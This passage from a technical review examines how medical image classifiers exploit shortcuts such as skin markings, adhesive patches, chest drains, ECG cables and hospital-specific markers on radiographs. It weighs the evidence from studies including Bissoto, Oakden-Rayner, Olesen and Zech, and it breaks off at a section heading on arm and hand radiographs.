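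Nauta and colleagues then inpainted the patches in the training images and retrained the classifier. Removing patches from benign test images now lowered specificity only from 0.999 to 0.993, but adding patches to malignant images still lowered sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. Other researchers had instead penalized the network during training for using the patch area.

That second drop is surprising, because the retrained network could not have learned to associate patches with benign lesions unless the inpainting left traces of them. Nauta and colleagues suggest that patches were now unfamiliar objects that made its output unreliable. If so, adding an artifact can change a diagnosis even when the training data contain no link between the two. Unfamiliarity may also explain the results for ink and scale bars, since nobody outside the companies knows how often either appeared in those networks'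 training data. It is a less likely explanation for Nauta and colleagues' first network, which was trained on thousands of patches.

### Diagnosis with the lesion hidden

An approach from the opposite direction is to hide the lesion and see whether a network can still diagnose it. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, used 2,594 ISIC images and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. The task was to separate melanomas from nevi and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths. They prepared four versions of every image:

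1. The complete image.
2. The image with the lesion blacked out, so that its outline remained visible.
3. The image with a black rectangle over the whole lesion, which hid the outline but not the approximate size.
4. The image with a black square of at least 250 by 250 pixels centered on the lesion. The images measured 299 by 299, so a centered square covered about 70% of the picture.

They trained and tested a separate Inception-v4 network on each version. In a follow-up, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* (2020), Bissoto, Valle and Avila repeated the experiment after replacing everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images. The table gives the AUC for both experiments.

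| Version | ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas | ISIC, average background | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas, average background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.771 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.690 |
| Rectangle over lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 | 0.672 |
| Large square | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 | 0.641 |

With the large square in place, the networks still reached an AUC of about 0.71. One trained and tested on completely black images scored 0.5, which is chance level. The researchers concluded that bias in the collections was inflating performance. They called the result shocking because 0.71 exceeds the AUC of 0.67 that 157 German dermatologists had reached on dermoscopic images.

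The comparison with dermatologists is weak. The dermatologists rated a different set of 100 images, all nevi or melanomas. The Atlas also contains many textbook cases, on which a seven-point checklist alone reached an AUC of 0.917.

A further difficulty is that the mask itself carried information about the diagnosis, as the table shows. When a black rectangle covers the lesion and the background is the same in every picture, apparently only the rectangle's size and position still vary, yet the networks scored 0.670 on ISIC, the same as the dermatologists. With the large square they scored 0.598, perhaps because the square still grew to cover very large lesions and still followed the lesion's position. By this rough estimate, between about half and two-thirds of the advantage over chance in the large-square test came from the mask's shape and position, and the rest came from the surrounding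 skin and artifacts.

Bissoto and colleagues saw signs of this in 2020 when they looked at which images their networks treated as similar. Lesion size and position had become much more important to networks trained with rectangular masks. Size is a legitimate clue, since melanomas tend to be larger, but the images have no common scale. In *Improving Lesion Detection by exploring bias on Skin Lesion dataset* (2020), Trivedi, Muppalla and colleagues also questioned the rectangular masks and proposed masks that follow the lesion's shape. But those masks leave the shape visible, and shape is a real clinical sign, so they can't show what the surroundings contribute alone.

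The rest of the signal might not come from artifacts either. Skin around a lesion can show sun damage or unusual blood vessels, which are real evidence about risk. Because every network was trained on the same kind of image it was tested on, the experiment shows only that the surroundings contain usable information. A network trained on images that include the lesion may make little use of that information.

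Nunnari, Ezema and Sonntag (2021), in *The Effects of Masking in Melanoma Image Classification with CNNs*, tested how hiding a lesion's surroundings affects classification. They used 7,818 images from ISIC 2018, including 1,113 of melanomas, and retrained VGG16 for each kind of mask. The AUC was 0.948 for complete images, 0.937 when a mask hid the outer 30% of the picture, and 0.930 when it hid nearly everything outside the lesion. Cropping to the lesion gave 0.955, which was not significantly different from the result for complete images. So classifiers can perform well above chance from the surroundings alone, but the surroundings add only one or two hundredths to the AUC when the lesion is visible.

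Nunnari and colleagues retrained their network after hiding the surroundings, so that small loss doesn't rule out that a network trained on complete images relies on ink. A network can use ink when it is available and still learn to classify lesions without it.

In 2019, Bissoto and colleagues also gave networks maps of five structures that dermatologists look for, such as pigment networks and globules. Adding these maps to the complete ISIC images did not improve the AUC, and networks given only the maps did worse than networks given only the skin around a blacked-out lesion. This suggests that the networks were not using clinical knowledge the way a dermatologist would. It could also mean that the maps were too coarse, since they show where a structure is but not whether it looks typical.

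### Seven artifacts and weak correlations

The 2020 study went looking for the culprits. Bissoto and colleagues checked all 2,594 ISIC images and 872 Atlas images by hand for seven artifacts:

- dark corners
- hair
- gel borders, left by the gel that doctors put between lens and skin
- gel bubbles
- rulers
- ink
- patches

They then found only modest correlations between individual artifacts and malignancy. They offer two explanations. A network might combine many weak cues into a strong one, or it might instead rely on subtle differences in equipment or procedure that people can't see. They think the second is more probable, although both could be true.

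Networks can detect the artifacts. When Bissoto and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each one, the AUC ranged from 0.853 for gel bubbles to 0.982 for rulers and patches. Even with 90% of the image hidden, it ranged from 0.713 to 0.979. The detectors did less well when transferred to the Atlas dataset, where the ink detector's AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.757, and to chance with 90% of the image hidden. These results do not show that a diagnostic network uses the artifacts.

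The network trained on complete images grouped pictures with oval outlines, whether the oval came from dark corners, a gel bubble, ink or the border of a large lesion, so it did not seem to sort them neatly by artifact. If networks respond to shapes that can come from different sources, the correlation for any one artifact could understate the combined effect of artifacts.

*Toward Artifact-Free Dermoscopy* gives more recent counts for a much larger part of the archive. It found dark corners in 9,187 of the 25,331 images in ISIC 2019 (36.3%), rulers in 3,445 (13.6%) and ink in 621 (2.5%). It doesn't count hair, gel or patches, or report how often each artifact appears with each diagnosis.

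### Trying to unlearn the artifacts

Bissoto and colleagues next tried to make a network ignore all seven artifacts. To test this, they built "trap sets", which exaggerate the correlations between artifacts and malignancy in the training images and reverse them in the test images. A network that relies on the artifacts therefore does well in training but poorly on the test images.

Untreated networks scored very high in training and validation, but their AUC on the test images was 0.526 for Inception-v4 and 0.447 for ResNet-18. This is good evidence that diagnostic networks will rely on these artifacts when the correlations are strong, though it doesn't establish how much they rely on them at the correlation strength found naturally in the archive.

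As a remedy, the researchers used an existing method called Learning Not To Learn. They first trained a network to separate benign from malignant lesions, then attached seven small classifiers to its early layers, one for each artifact. As these classifiers learned to detect the artifacts, the method reversed their training signal before passing it to the early layers, which pushed those layers to discard the information the classifiers were using.

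The treatment helped only a little. For ResNet-18, the AUC on the trap test rose from 0.447 to 0.514, which is still about chance. On the Atlas it rose from 0.722 to 0.760 for dermoscopic images and from 0.658 to 0.682 for ordinary clinical photographs. The largest reported gain was from 0.634 to 0.701 on the clinical photographs, but this compared an untreated Inception-v4 with the deeper ResNet-152 after treatment, so some of the gain may be due to the change of network.

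Bissoto and colleagues attribute the failure to entanglement. Hair, gel bubbles and rulers often lie across the lesion, so the features that detect them overlap with those that detect disease. Other artifacts are unlikely to explain the result, because the trap sets exaggerated the same seven that the method targeted. Attaching the detectors to later layers, making them deeper, and training on all of ISIC 2019 with automatically inferred labels didn't help either. Replacing the background did better on the trap test, at 0.624 for ResNet-18, but lowered the AUC on the dermoscopic Atlas images to 0.705.

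### Strong effects from weak correlations

Winkler and colleagues found that ink more than tripled false alarms, while Bissoto and colleagues found that ink and six other artifacts correlate only modestly with malignancy. Both results can be true, because a correlation over a whole archive depends heavily on how common the artifact is.

In Nauta and colleagues' images, every image with a patch is labelled benign. The correlation between patches and malignancy is only about −0.30, where −1 is a perfect inverse relation, because more than half of the benign images have no patch. Adding a patch nevertheless made the network miss most cancers.

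The correlation can be even smaller for a rare artifact. Suppose that 20% of the images in an archive are malignant and 2.5% have ink, and that half of the inked lesions are malignant. Ink then raises the chance of malignancy from 20% to 50%, but the correlation is only about 0.12, and ink alone would predict malignancy with an AUC of about 0.52. On these assumptions, ink could hardly explain why networks reach an AUC of 0.71 with the lesion hidden, but a network could still learn to raise its score sharply whenever it detects ink.

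The two studies also used different data. The correlations come from ISIC and the Atlas, while the approved network was trained on its own collection of more than 120,000 images, in which ink may have been more common or more closely tied to melanoma. An added object may also change a diagnosis without any correlation, as Nauta and colleagues' retrained network shows.

The paired photographs are therefore much better evidence of how ink will affect a particular classifier than the archive's correlations are. The correlations are more useful for judging benchmark scores, where common artifacts matter most. Dark corners appear in more than a third of ISIC 2019, so they could shift an average noticeably even if each one changed a score only slightly. Ink appears in one image in forty, so a classifier could misread most inked moles with very little effect on its benchmark score.

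## Do chest X-ray classifiers detect the disease or the medical device?

Most of the evidence about devices on chest radiographs compares patients who have the device with patients who don't. Researchers can photograph the same mole with and without ink, but they can't remove a patient's chest drain just to test whether a classifier's output changes. The best-known comparison is in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), and it began with a radiologist reviewing a network's mistakes.

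### The cases the network missed

The network was a DenseNet-121, a standard image network, trained on NIH-CXR14 (also called ChestX-ray14) to reproduce an earlier published classifier. The radiologist reviewed its false positives and false negatives and noticed that pneumothorax cases without a chest drain were very common among the false negatives. To measure the effect, Luke Oakden-Rayner, himself a radiologist, labeled the pneumothorax cases in the test set by whether a drain was visible, and found one in about 80% of them.

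The sensitivities in the table come from the longer version that Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) published under the same title. They apply at a lenient cutoff that flags half the patients without pneumothorax.

| Pneumothorax cases | AUC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| All | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Even at that cutoff, the network missed about 15 in every 100 cases without a drain, compared with 1 in 100 with one.

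The cases without a drain matter most because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that treated patients are at almost no risk, which may slightly overstate their safety, since a drain can block or slip. Even so, the overall AUC of 0.87 mostly reflects performance on patients who have already been treated, for whom an automatic alarm would come too late to be useful.

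The researchers call the general problem hidden stratification: a single label covers subgroups that differ in clinically important ways, and nobody has labeled the subgroups, so an average can hide poor performance on one of them. They describe three ways to look for it:

- **Schema completion:** someone decides in advance which subgroups matter and labels the test images accordingly. This can't reveal a subgroup that nobody thought of.
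- **Error auditing:** someone looks through the model's mistakes for a pattern, as the radiologist did here. It depends on that person noticing the pattern.
- **Algorithmic measurement:** software groups the images, and a person then checks whether the groups with many errors have something in common.

They also tried the algorithmic approach on the drains, using *k*-means, a simple clustering method, to group the pneumothorax images by the network's internal features just before the final output. Drains appeared in 17% of images in a cluster with many errors and 84% of images in a cluster with few. Clustering could therefore have helped identify the drains without the radiologist's audit, although a person would still have needed to recognize what separated the clusters. The same method failed on a collection of bone X-rays, where the two clusters had nearly equal shares of images with metal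 hardware (29% and 26%).

### Figures that do not quite add up

The three AUCs are hard to reconcile with the 80% figure. An AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly, so if both groups of pneumothorax cases are compared with the same patients without pneumothorax, the overall AUC must be the weighted mean of the two groups' AUCs. That mean is 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91, but the reported AUC is 0.87. The overall sensitivity is also lower than expected, at 0.94 instead of 0.96. Rounding is too small to explain either difference. The overall AUC would require about 59% of the cases to have a drain, and the overall sensitivity would require about 64%.

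Later labels also give lower shares of images with drains. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) released drain labels for 3,543 other pneumothorax images from NIH-CXR14. *Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in those labels, drains appear in 49.5% of the images of men and 42.8% of the images of women. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) counts drains in 1,692 of the 2,665 pneumothorax images in its NIH-CXR14 test set, or 63%. With that share, the weighted means are 0.88 for the AUC and 0.94 for the sensitivity, very close to the reported values. This could be a coincidence, but it may mean that the overall figures in the 2019 study cover more images than the radiologist's drain labels do.

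The two sets of labels describe different patients, so the difference between 80% and 43–50% may not be due to the later annotators, two of the researchers, who had no medical training. Cheplygina and colleagues received the radiologist's labels for 1,592 images and removed those images, along with any others of the same patients, before labeling the rest. Drains could have been more common in the radiologist's set.

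The evidence on label quality is also fairly reassuring. Both annotators studied guides to chest tubes, labeled every image independently and recorded how sure they were. The released labels cover only images on which both were certain. Cheplygina and colleagues trained a drain detector on these labels, and it reached an AUC of 0.92 on their own test images and 0.90 on a held-out set with the radiologist's labels. The annotators and the radiologist therefore seem to recognize much the same objects as drains. However, the AUC doesn't depend on a cutoff, so they may still differ in how many doubtful tubes they counted.

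The uncertainty about how common drains are affects how much the overall AUC overstates performance on untreated patients, but not the gap between 0.94 and 0.77.

### A missing drain or a harder diagnosis

The gap may arise because the network relies on the drain or because cases without drains are harder. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists often miss small untreated pneumothoraces because they are subtle, and that this subtlety may exaggerate the gap.

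Their own results for hip fractures show how large a gap can be without any artifact. A network with an AUC of 0.994 had a sensitivity of 98.1% overall but only 90.0% on subtle fractures. Subtle fractures are harder to detect, so no shortcut is needed to explain the gap.

They also report a positive predictive value, the share of flagged images that really show pneumothorax, of 0.90 for cases with drains and 0.60 for cases without. Much of this difference may come from group size, which would make it weaker evidence that the network detects drains. Suppose the network were equally sensitive in both groups and the same 4 false alarms were counted against each. With four times as many drained cases, it might correctly flag 36 of them and 9 undrained ones, giving values of 36/40, or 0.90, and 9/13, or 0.69. On these assumptions, only the drop from 0.69 to 0.60 would need another explanation.

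Graf, Sitek and colleagues (2020), in *Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays*, provide some evidence that the difficulty of undrained cases does not fully explain why the 2019 network performed worse on them. Their system outlines the lungs, then classifies the image, including the small patches most likely to contain pneumothorax. They used it to find real cases that had been missed in a large set of studies, and they report comparable performance with and without chest tubes. If undrained cases were always much harder, their system should have performed worse on them too. But their images came from a different mix of patients, so the comparison with the 2019 network is only suggestive.

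In the MURA collection of bone X-rays, by contrast, detecting the device is part of the task. The collection labels images of limbs as normal or abnormal, and implanted metal counts as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on 13,942 cases and tested it on 714. Its AUC was 0.98 for abnormal images with hardware, compared with 0.91 overall and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease.

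The result also suggests that networks detect metal easily. Hardware appeared in only 11% of the abnormal images, and the original labels identified it less reliably than fractures, yet the network performed better on hardware. The researchers attribute this to metal being the densest material in the image, which makes it the brightest. In an emergency department looking for new fractures, the same network would be misleading because it would flag patients for plates that surgeons had put in years before.

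### The same gap in a second collection

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues tested whether the drain result holds for another network, another hospital and other annotators. Two data science students with no experience of medical images independently labeled drains in CheXpert. They discussed disagreements and discarded any image they couldn't agree on, until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains. For NIH-CXR14, the researchers used Oakden-Rayner's labels.

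They trained DenseNet-121 networks on CheXpert alone, using between 4,000 and 24,000 images, half of them with pneumothorax. Each test used 300 images with pneumothorax and 300 with neither pneumothorax nor a drain. Only the share of pneumothorax images with a drain varied between tests. The table gives the mean AUC over three training samples.

| Pneumothorax images in the test | CheXpert, 4,000 training images | CheXpert, 24,000 | NIH-CXR14, 4,000 | NIH-CXR14, 24,000 |
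|---|---|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.802 | 0.847 | 0.753 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.743 | 0.810 | 0.677 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.698 | 0.767 | 0.582 | 0.655 |

Excluding images with drains from the mixed test lowered the AUC from 0.810 to 0.767 on CheXpert, and from 0.744 to 0.655 on NIH-CXR14. The CheXpert figures are consistent with each other, since the mean of 0.847 and 0.767 is 0.807, close to the mixed-test AUC of 0.810.

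Training on six times as much data improved every score but left most of the gap between cases with and without drains. The gap narrowed from 0.104 to 0.080 on CheXpert and from 0.171 to 0.156 on NIH-CXR14, but the NIH-CXR14 change is too small to mean much given how widely results varied between training samples. One would expect the gap to persist if drains were just as common in the added images.

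When the best-trained networks were moved from CheXpert to NIH-CXR14, their AUC fell by only 0.036 on drained cases but by 0.112 on undrained ones. A developer who tested on mostly drained cases from another hospital would have concluded that the network transferred well and missed the larger drop on undrained cases.

Murali and colleagues also closely reproduced the 2019 result in NIH-CXR14, using drain labels from a third source. They worked with radiologists to list terms for chest tubes, searched the reports of a different collection for those terms, and trained a detector on the results. Errors in any one set of labels are therefore unlikely to have created the gap.

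Neither replication separates reliance on drains from the difficulty of undrained cases, though, because those cases may be subtler in every hospital. None of the comparison images in Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues' tests had a drain, so relying on drains could only help a network's performance. One network had evidently learned something about pneumothorax besides the drain, because in a map of its internal features, pneumothorax images with and without drains overlapped, while images without pneumothorax lay mostly apart.

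### Drains in patients without a pneumothorax

Patients who have a chest drain but no pneumothorax provide a better test of whether a classifier detects the drain. A classifier may give low scores to undrained patients with pneumothorax because their disease is hard to detect, but that can't explain why a drain would raise the score of a patient without pneumothorax.

Olesen and colleagues made this comparison after using a slice discovery method, a more elaborate version of the 2019 clustering. A "slice" here is a set of images with something in common, and the aim is to find slices on which a model does badly without knowing beforehand what they share. They trained ResNet50 networks on NIH-CXR14 and CheXpert, then proceeded as follows:

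1. They took each image's features from the layer just before the network's output.
2. They added a layer that compresses these features to 128 numbers, and trained only that layer to predict the diagnosis. This tends to keep the information that matters to the prediction and discard the rest.
3. They sorted the images into clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats each cluster as a cloud of points with its own center and spread. They did this separately for images with and without the disease.
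4. They ranked the clusters by Brier score, the mean squared difference between the network's score and the true label (1 or 0). A diseased image adds 0.01 if the network scores it 0.9, and 0.64 if it scores it 0.2. They allowed for statistical uncertainty, so that a small cluster wouldn't come out best or worst by luck.

The best and worst clusters differed in how many of their images had drains, which led the researchers to compare the network's scores by drain status directly. Scores were consistently higher for images with drains in both collections and both sexes. In CheXpert, where the labels also covered patients without pneumothorax, this held for those patients too. The network did worst on people with a drain but no pneumothorax and on people with a pneumothorax but no drain. (One sentence in the paper describes the clusters the other way round, but this seems to be a slip, because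 it contradicts the scores.)

This is the strongest evidence here that networks rely on drains, though it still compares different patients. Some of the drained patients labeled as free of pneumothorax may have had a little air left that the report didn't mention. Others may have had lung disease that the network mistook for pneumothorax. Olesen and colleagues found that other illnesses were also distributed differently between the best and worst clusters, but they didn't investigate these as an alternative explanation.

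### Men, women and drains

The same study connects drains to an earlier finding that chest X-ray classifiers performed differently for men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. Another study had already dismissed breast shadows, one obvious anatomical explanation, as a factor.

Drains could also explain the performance gap between men and women. In the labeled CheXpert images without pneumothorax, 23.0% of men had a drain, compared with 14.7% of women. Among patients with pneumothorax, the shares were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 50.2%. A classifier that only checked for a drain would, by the formula for a yes-or-no cue, have an AUC of (1 + 0.505 − 0.230)/2 = 0.64 for men and (1 + 0.502 − 0.147)/2 = 0.68 for women. It would perform worse for men without using any anatomical difference between the sexes.

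Olesen and colleagues tested the idea by comparing the AUC for men and women in CheXpert before and after equalizing the share of drains between the sexes. The difference was significant before (*p* < 0.001) but not after (*p* > 0.1). They concluded that reliance on drains causes a large part of the gap.

The conclusion is plausible, but the test is weaker than it looks from the *p*-values. A difference that is no longer significant may have shrunk without disappearing. The comparison also used ten random splits of the same collection, so the results come from overlapping data and aren't independent. The share of images with drains in the labeled set may also differ from the share in CheXpert as a whole. The students had searched for 300 pneumothorax cases with drains and needed as many without, which could be why the share among diseased patients is so close to half for both sexes.

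Drains don't seem to explain every difference in classifier performance between the sexes. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found generally higher AUCs for women, including in tests where all the pneumothorax images had a drain or none did. No comparison image had a drain, so an unequal share of drains can't have produced a difference in those tests. The researchers thought the finding needed further investigation.

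### ECG cables and pacemakers

Olesen and colleagues also used the slice discovery method for atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung. They noticed that the best and worst clusters seemed to differ in the presence of ECG cables, the wires that connect a patient to a heart monitor, which they had not set out to study. To check this, they labeled 100 random images from each cluster.

| Images | Worst cluster, share with ECG cables | Best cluster, share with ECG cables |
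|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

The network did badly on patients who had cables but no atelectasis, and it did best on patients who had both. This is what would happen if cables raised the network's score for atelectasis.

But the network may be responding to something that accompanies the cables. Hospitals mostly monitor seriously ill patients, and staff often X-ray these patients in bed with portable equipment. A network that responded to the posture or the look of a bedside film would produce similar clusters even if it ignored the cables. The researchers suggest that cables may also explain differences between men and women in atelectasis, but they didn't repeat the balancing test they had used for drains.

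*Ensuring Medical AI Safety* reports that pacemakers are more common in CheXpert images of patients with enlarged hearts than in images of healthy patients. The researchers also found a direction in a network's internal features that separates images with pacemakers from those without. It appeared in the later layers but not the early ones, and they used it to retrieve pacemaker images that the existing labels had missed. These findings show that the network encodes pacemakers, but not that pacemakers change its diagnoses, because the researchers measured reliance in CheXpert using a brightness shift they had added to the images.

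*Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation* (2023) made pacemaker labels for CheXpert public, which allows further tests of whether classifiers rely on pacemakers. Its own test sets for digitally removing devices are small, with 202 pacemaker images and 164 drain images.

### The labels that are still missing

Drains remain a standard test of shortcut learning in 2026, but good drain labels are scarce for patients without a pneumothorax, who matter most to the test. Cheplygina and colleagues labeled drains in NIH-CXR14 only for patients with a pneumothorax. Researchers who need labels for other patients usually train a drain detector and use its output.

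The quality of these labels varies. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) reports a detector with 100% sensitivity and 97.1% accuracy on held-out images from Cheplygina and colleagues' set. That set contains few if any NIH-CXR14 images without pneumothorax, so the result is weak evidence of how the detector performs on such images, and the researchers warn of errors in the labels they produced. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) describes a detector for CheXpert that reached an AUC of only 0.84 on 60 test images. To limit errors, the researchers kept just the images with the most extreme scores, which probably excludes patients whose drains are hard to see.

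Pedersen and colleagues used a detector to automatically label drains in the 22,931 NIH-CXR14 test images without pneumothorax. By these labels, 46% of the patients had a drain, which seems far too many compared with 15% to 23% in CheXpert. But when the researchers inspected five images themselves, they found a drain in three that had been labeled as having none. The detector may therefore produce both false positives and false negatives.

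Poor labels matter less when every patient in a comparison has the same drain status, but such a comparison can't reveal whether a classifier relies on drains. Pedersen and colleagues tested a classifier built on a network pretrained on radiographs and reports. Its AUC was 0.840 among patients with drains and 0.812 among patients without, a much smaller gap than in 2019. But a cue that every patient in a group shares can't help rank them, so even heavy reliance on drains could leave only a small gap. Reliance would show up in comparisons between undrained patients with a pneumothorax and drained patients without one, but those comparisons depend on the least reliable labels.

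## What do classifiers learn from text and side markers on radiographs?

Most of the text on a radiograph is about who took the image, where, and with what equipment, whereas a chest drain shows that doctors have treated the patient. A classifier can still use the text to predict disease, because some hospitals and wards have far more sick patients than others.

Radiographers can't simply leave the text off. As Murphy notes in *X-ray markers may skew AI's ability to interpret extremity radiographs*, they are required to annotate images to show orientation and positioning. Several kinds of marking are common:

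- Side markers, the letters L and R, are often metal tokens that the radiographer places in the corner of the field of view. The side rarely says much about disease, but the token's typeface, size and position can differ between hospitals.
- Initials identify the person who took the image, and so perhaps the shift, room or department.
- A "portable" label means that staff took the machine to the bedside, often because the patient was too ill to travel.
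- Burned-in text is part of the picture itself, so it remains when someone strips the patient's details from the rest of the file.
- Arrows usually mean that someone prepared the image for teaching or publication.

*Classification of racehorse limb radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* reports that 99% of the images in two earlier studies of human limbs had side markers, compared with 19.3% of its own. In *Effectiveness of Deep Learning Algorithms to Determine Laterality in Radiographs*, Filice and Frantz (2019) report that networks distinguished left from right with an AUC of 0.999 across nine body parts. The marker's letter is the obvious cue, although the anatomy may also have helped.

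### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

The best-known study of hospital markings is *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018). It used 158,323 chest radiographs from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient care network at Indiana University. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana.

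The researchers trained DenseNet-121 networks on images from the NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. They used the Indiana images only for testing. The table gives the AUC for detecting pneumonia in patients who were not in the training data.

| Training images | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai combined | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
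| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on data from both hospitals scored high on the combined test, with an AUC of 0.931. Within each hospital, it did about as well as a network trained only on that hospital's data. The improvement appeared only when the test mixed patients from the two hospitals.

Mixing images from different hospitals raises the AUC because the hospital predicts the label. Based on the overall pneumonia rates, about 92% of the pneumonia images in the combined test came from Mount Sinai, compared with about 20% of the images without pneumonia. Predicting pneumonia only from whether an image came from Mount Sinai would therefore give an AUC of (1 + 0.92 − 0.20)/2 = 0.86. Zech and colleagues got almost the same figure, 0.861, from a model that ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate.

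In the combined test, about three in four pairs of a diseased and a healthy patient come from different hospitals, so the AUC mostly measures how well a network ranks patients across hospitals. A network trained only on Mount Sinai images could not learn to tell the two hospitals apart, and it scored 0.862. Adding NIH images to the training set raised the AUC to 0.931 but did not meaningfully improve the ranking within either hospital. The network had probably learned to give Mount Sinai images higher scores.

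Part of what the classifier learned may have been a difference in labeling rather than disease. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable radiographs of inpatients, who are sicker on average. But the software that labeled them was also readier than the other sources to count a radiologist's mention of possible pneumonia as a case. A hospital marking can therefore predict reporting and labeling practices as well as how many patients were ill.

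The result at Indiana is harder to interpret. The jointly trained network's AUC fell from 0.931 to 0.815 there, which was still higher than either single-hospital network achieved. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885 and the three networks can't be ranked reliably. Pooling the hospitals didn't obviously make the network worse for Indiana's patients, but it produced a test AUC of 0.931 that the network would not have reached at any single hospital in practice.

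### Changing only the pneumonia rates

The hospitals differed in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so Zech and colleagues also built five artificial cohorts. Each contained 10,000 NIH patients and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and equal rates for men and women. Only the split of pneumonia cases between the two hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, both hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
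|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When its training hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from those hospitals. As the rates diverged, the internal AUC rose, whichever hospital had more pneumonia. This is much better evidence of reliance than the first comparison, because the researchers changed the link between hospital and disease while keeping cohort size and the overall pneumonia rate the same.

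The Indiana column also suggests that networks trained on unequal rates learned less about pneumonia itself, as expected when an easier cue predicts many of the labels. But the intervals are wide and overlap even between the best and worst cohorts (0.645 to 0.819 and 0.552 to 0.730), so the drop at Indiana is less certain than the internal rise.

### Would erasing the token have been enough?

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an image came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%), 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%) and 737 of 771 Indiana images (95.6%). Heat maps showed strong contributions from the corners of the image, particularly from the metal side token.

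Zech and colleagues' cohorts are good evidence that the pneumonia networks relied on which hospital a radiograph came from, but they don't establish that the networks identified the hospital by the token. The heat maps came from the network that identified hospitals, and the researchers did not erase the token and rerun a pneumonia network. Even so, retellings of this study often treat the token as what the pneumonia classifier had learned.

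The network probably didn't need the token to identify the hospital. When its last image layer was divided into a 7-by-7 grid, an average of 35.7 of the 49 cells indicated the right hospital with at least 95% certainty across 100 NIH images, and no image had fewer than 21 such cells. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because each cell in such a late layer draws on a much larger area of the image than its own square, so a cell over the lung might be responding partly to a token some distance away.

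Removing pixels before training avoids this problem. Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, trained networks to tell which of four public collections a chest radiograph came from. They took 100,000 images from each collection, converted them to the same format and size, and made several reduced versions. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of images assigned to a collection that came from it with the share of that collection's images that were correctly identified. Guessing would score about 25 out of 100.

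| What the network could see | Average F1 score, ResNet50 |
|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs, top corners blacked out | 99.28 |
| Lungs, heart and nearby vessels only | 98.96 |
| Flat map of organs, with no X-ray texture | 86.59 |
| Thin outlines of organs | 88.62 |

The network still identified which collection an image came from almost every time when everything except the lungs, heart and nearby vessels was removed. It could usually do so even from outlines alone. The outlines might reflect the patients' age, build or position, or how the outlining software performed on each collection. The near-perfect scores on real tissue may also partly result from processing by the people who published the collections. PadChest images, for example, were originally smaller than the rest. Whatever the cause, a diagnostic network trained on pooled collections could exploit the same traces.

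In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) identify contrast and sharpness as two likely traces. Both are global features that depend on the X-ray system and its settings, and both can act as shortcuts in COVID-19 data.

Erasing the token before training would therefore have removed only one of many ways to identify the hospital, much as with the knee X-rays. Changing the network's architecture doesn't seem to solve the problem either. Pedersen and colleagues cite tests by Rafferty and Rajan across the same four collections, in which no architecture was consistently robust to a change of source.

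### Wards within one hospital

Training and using a classifier at a single hospital does not necessarily avoid the problem. Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify whether a portable radiograph from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images.

The researchers found the reason only after looking through the images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers. The emergency department's images were stored with inverted colors, so that air looked white, and had distinctive text giving the side and the word "portable". The text and the inverted colors, a global cue, carried exactly the same information.

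Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%). But even a network that identified the department perfectly could use it to predict pneumonia with an AUC of only about 0.51, because more than nine in ten of these radiographs came from the wards, whether or not the patient had pneumonia. The risk of a network relying on this shortcut would be greater in a hospital where, for example, intensive care and outpatient clinics used different machines and contributed similar numbers of images.

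### Labels on arm and hand radiographs

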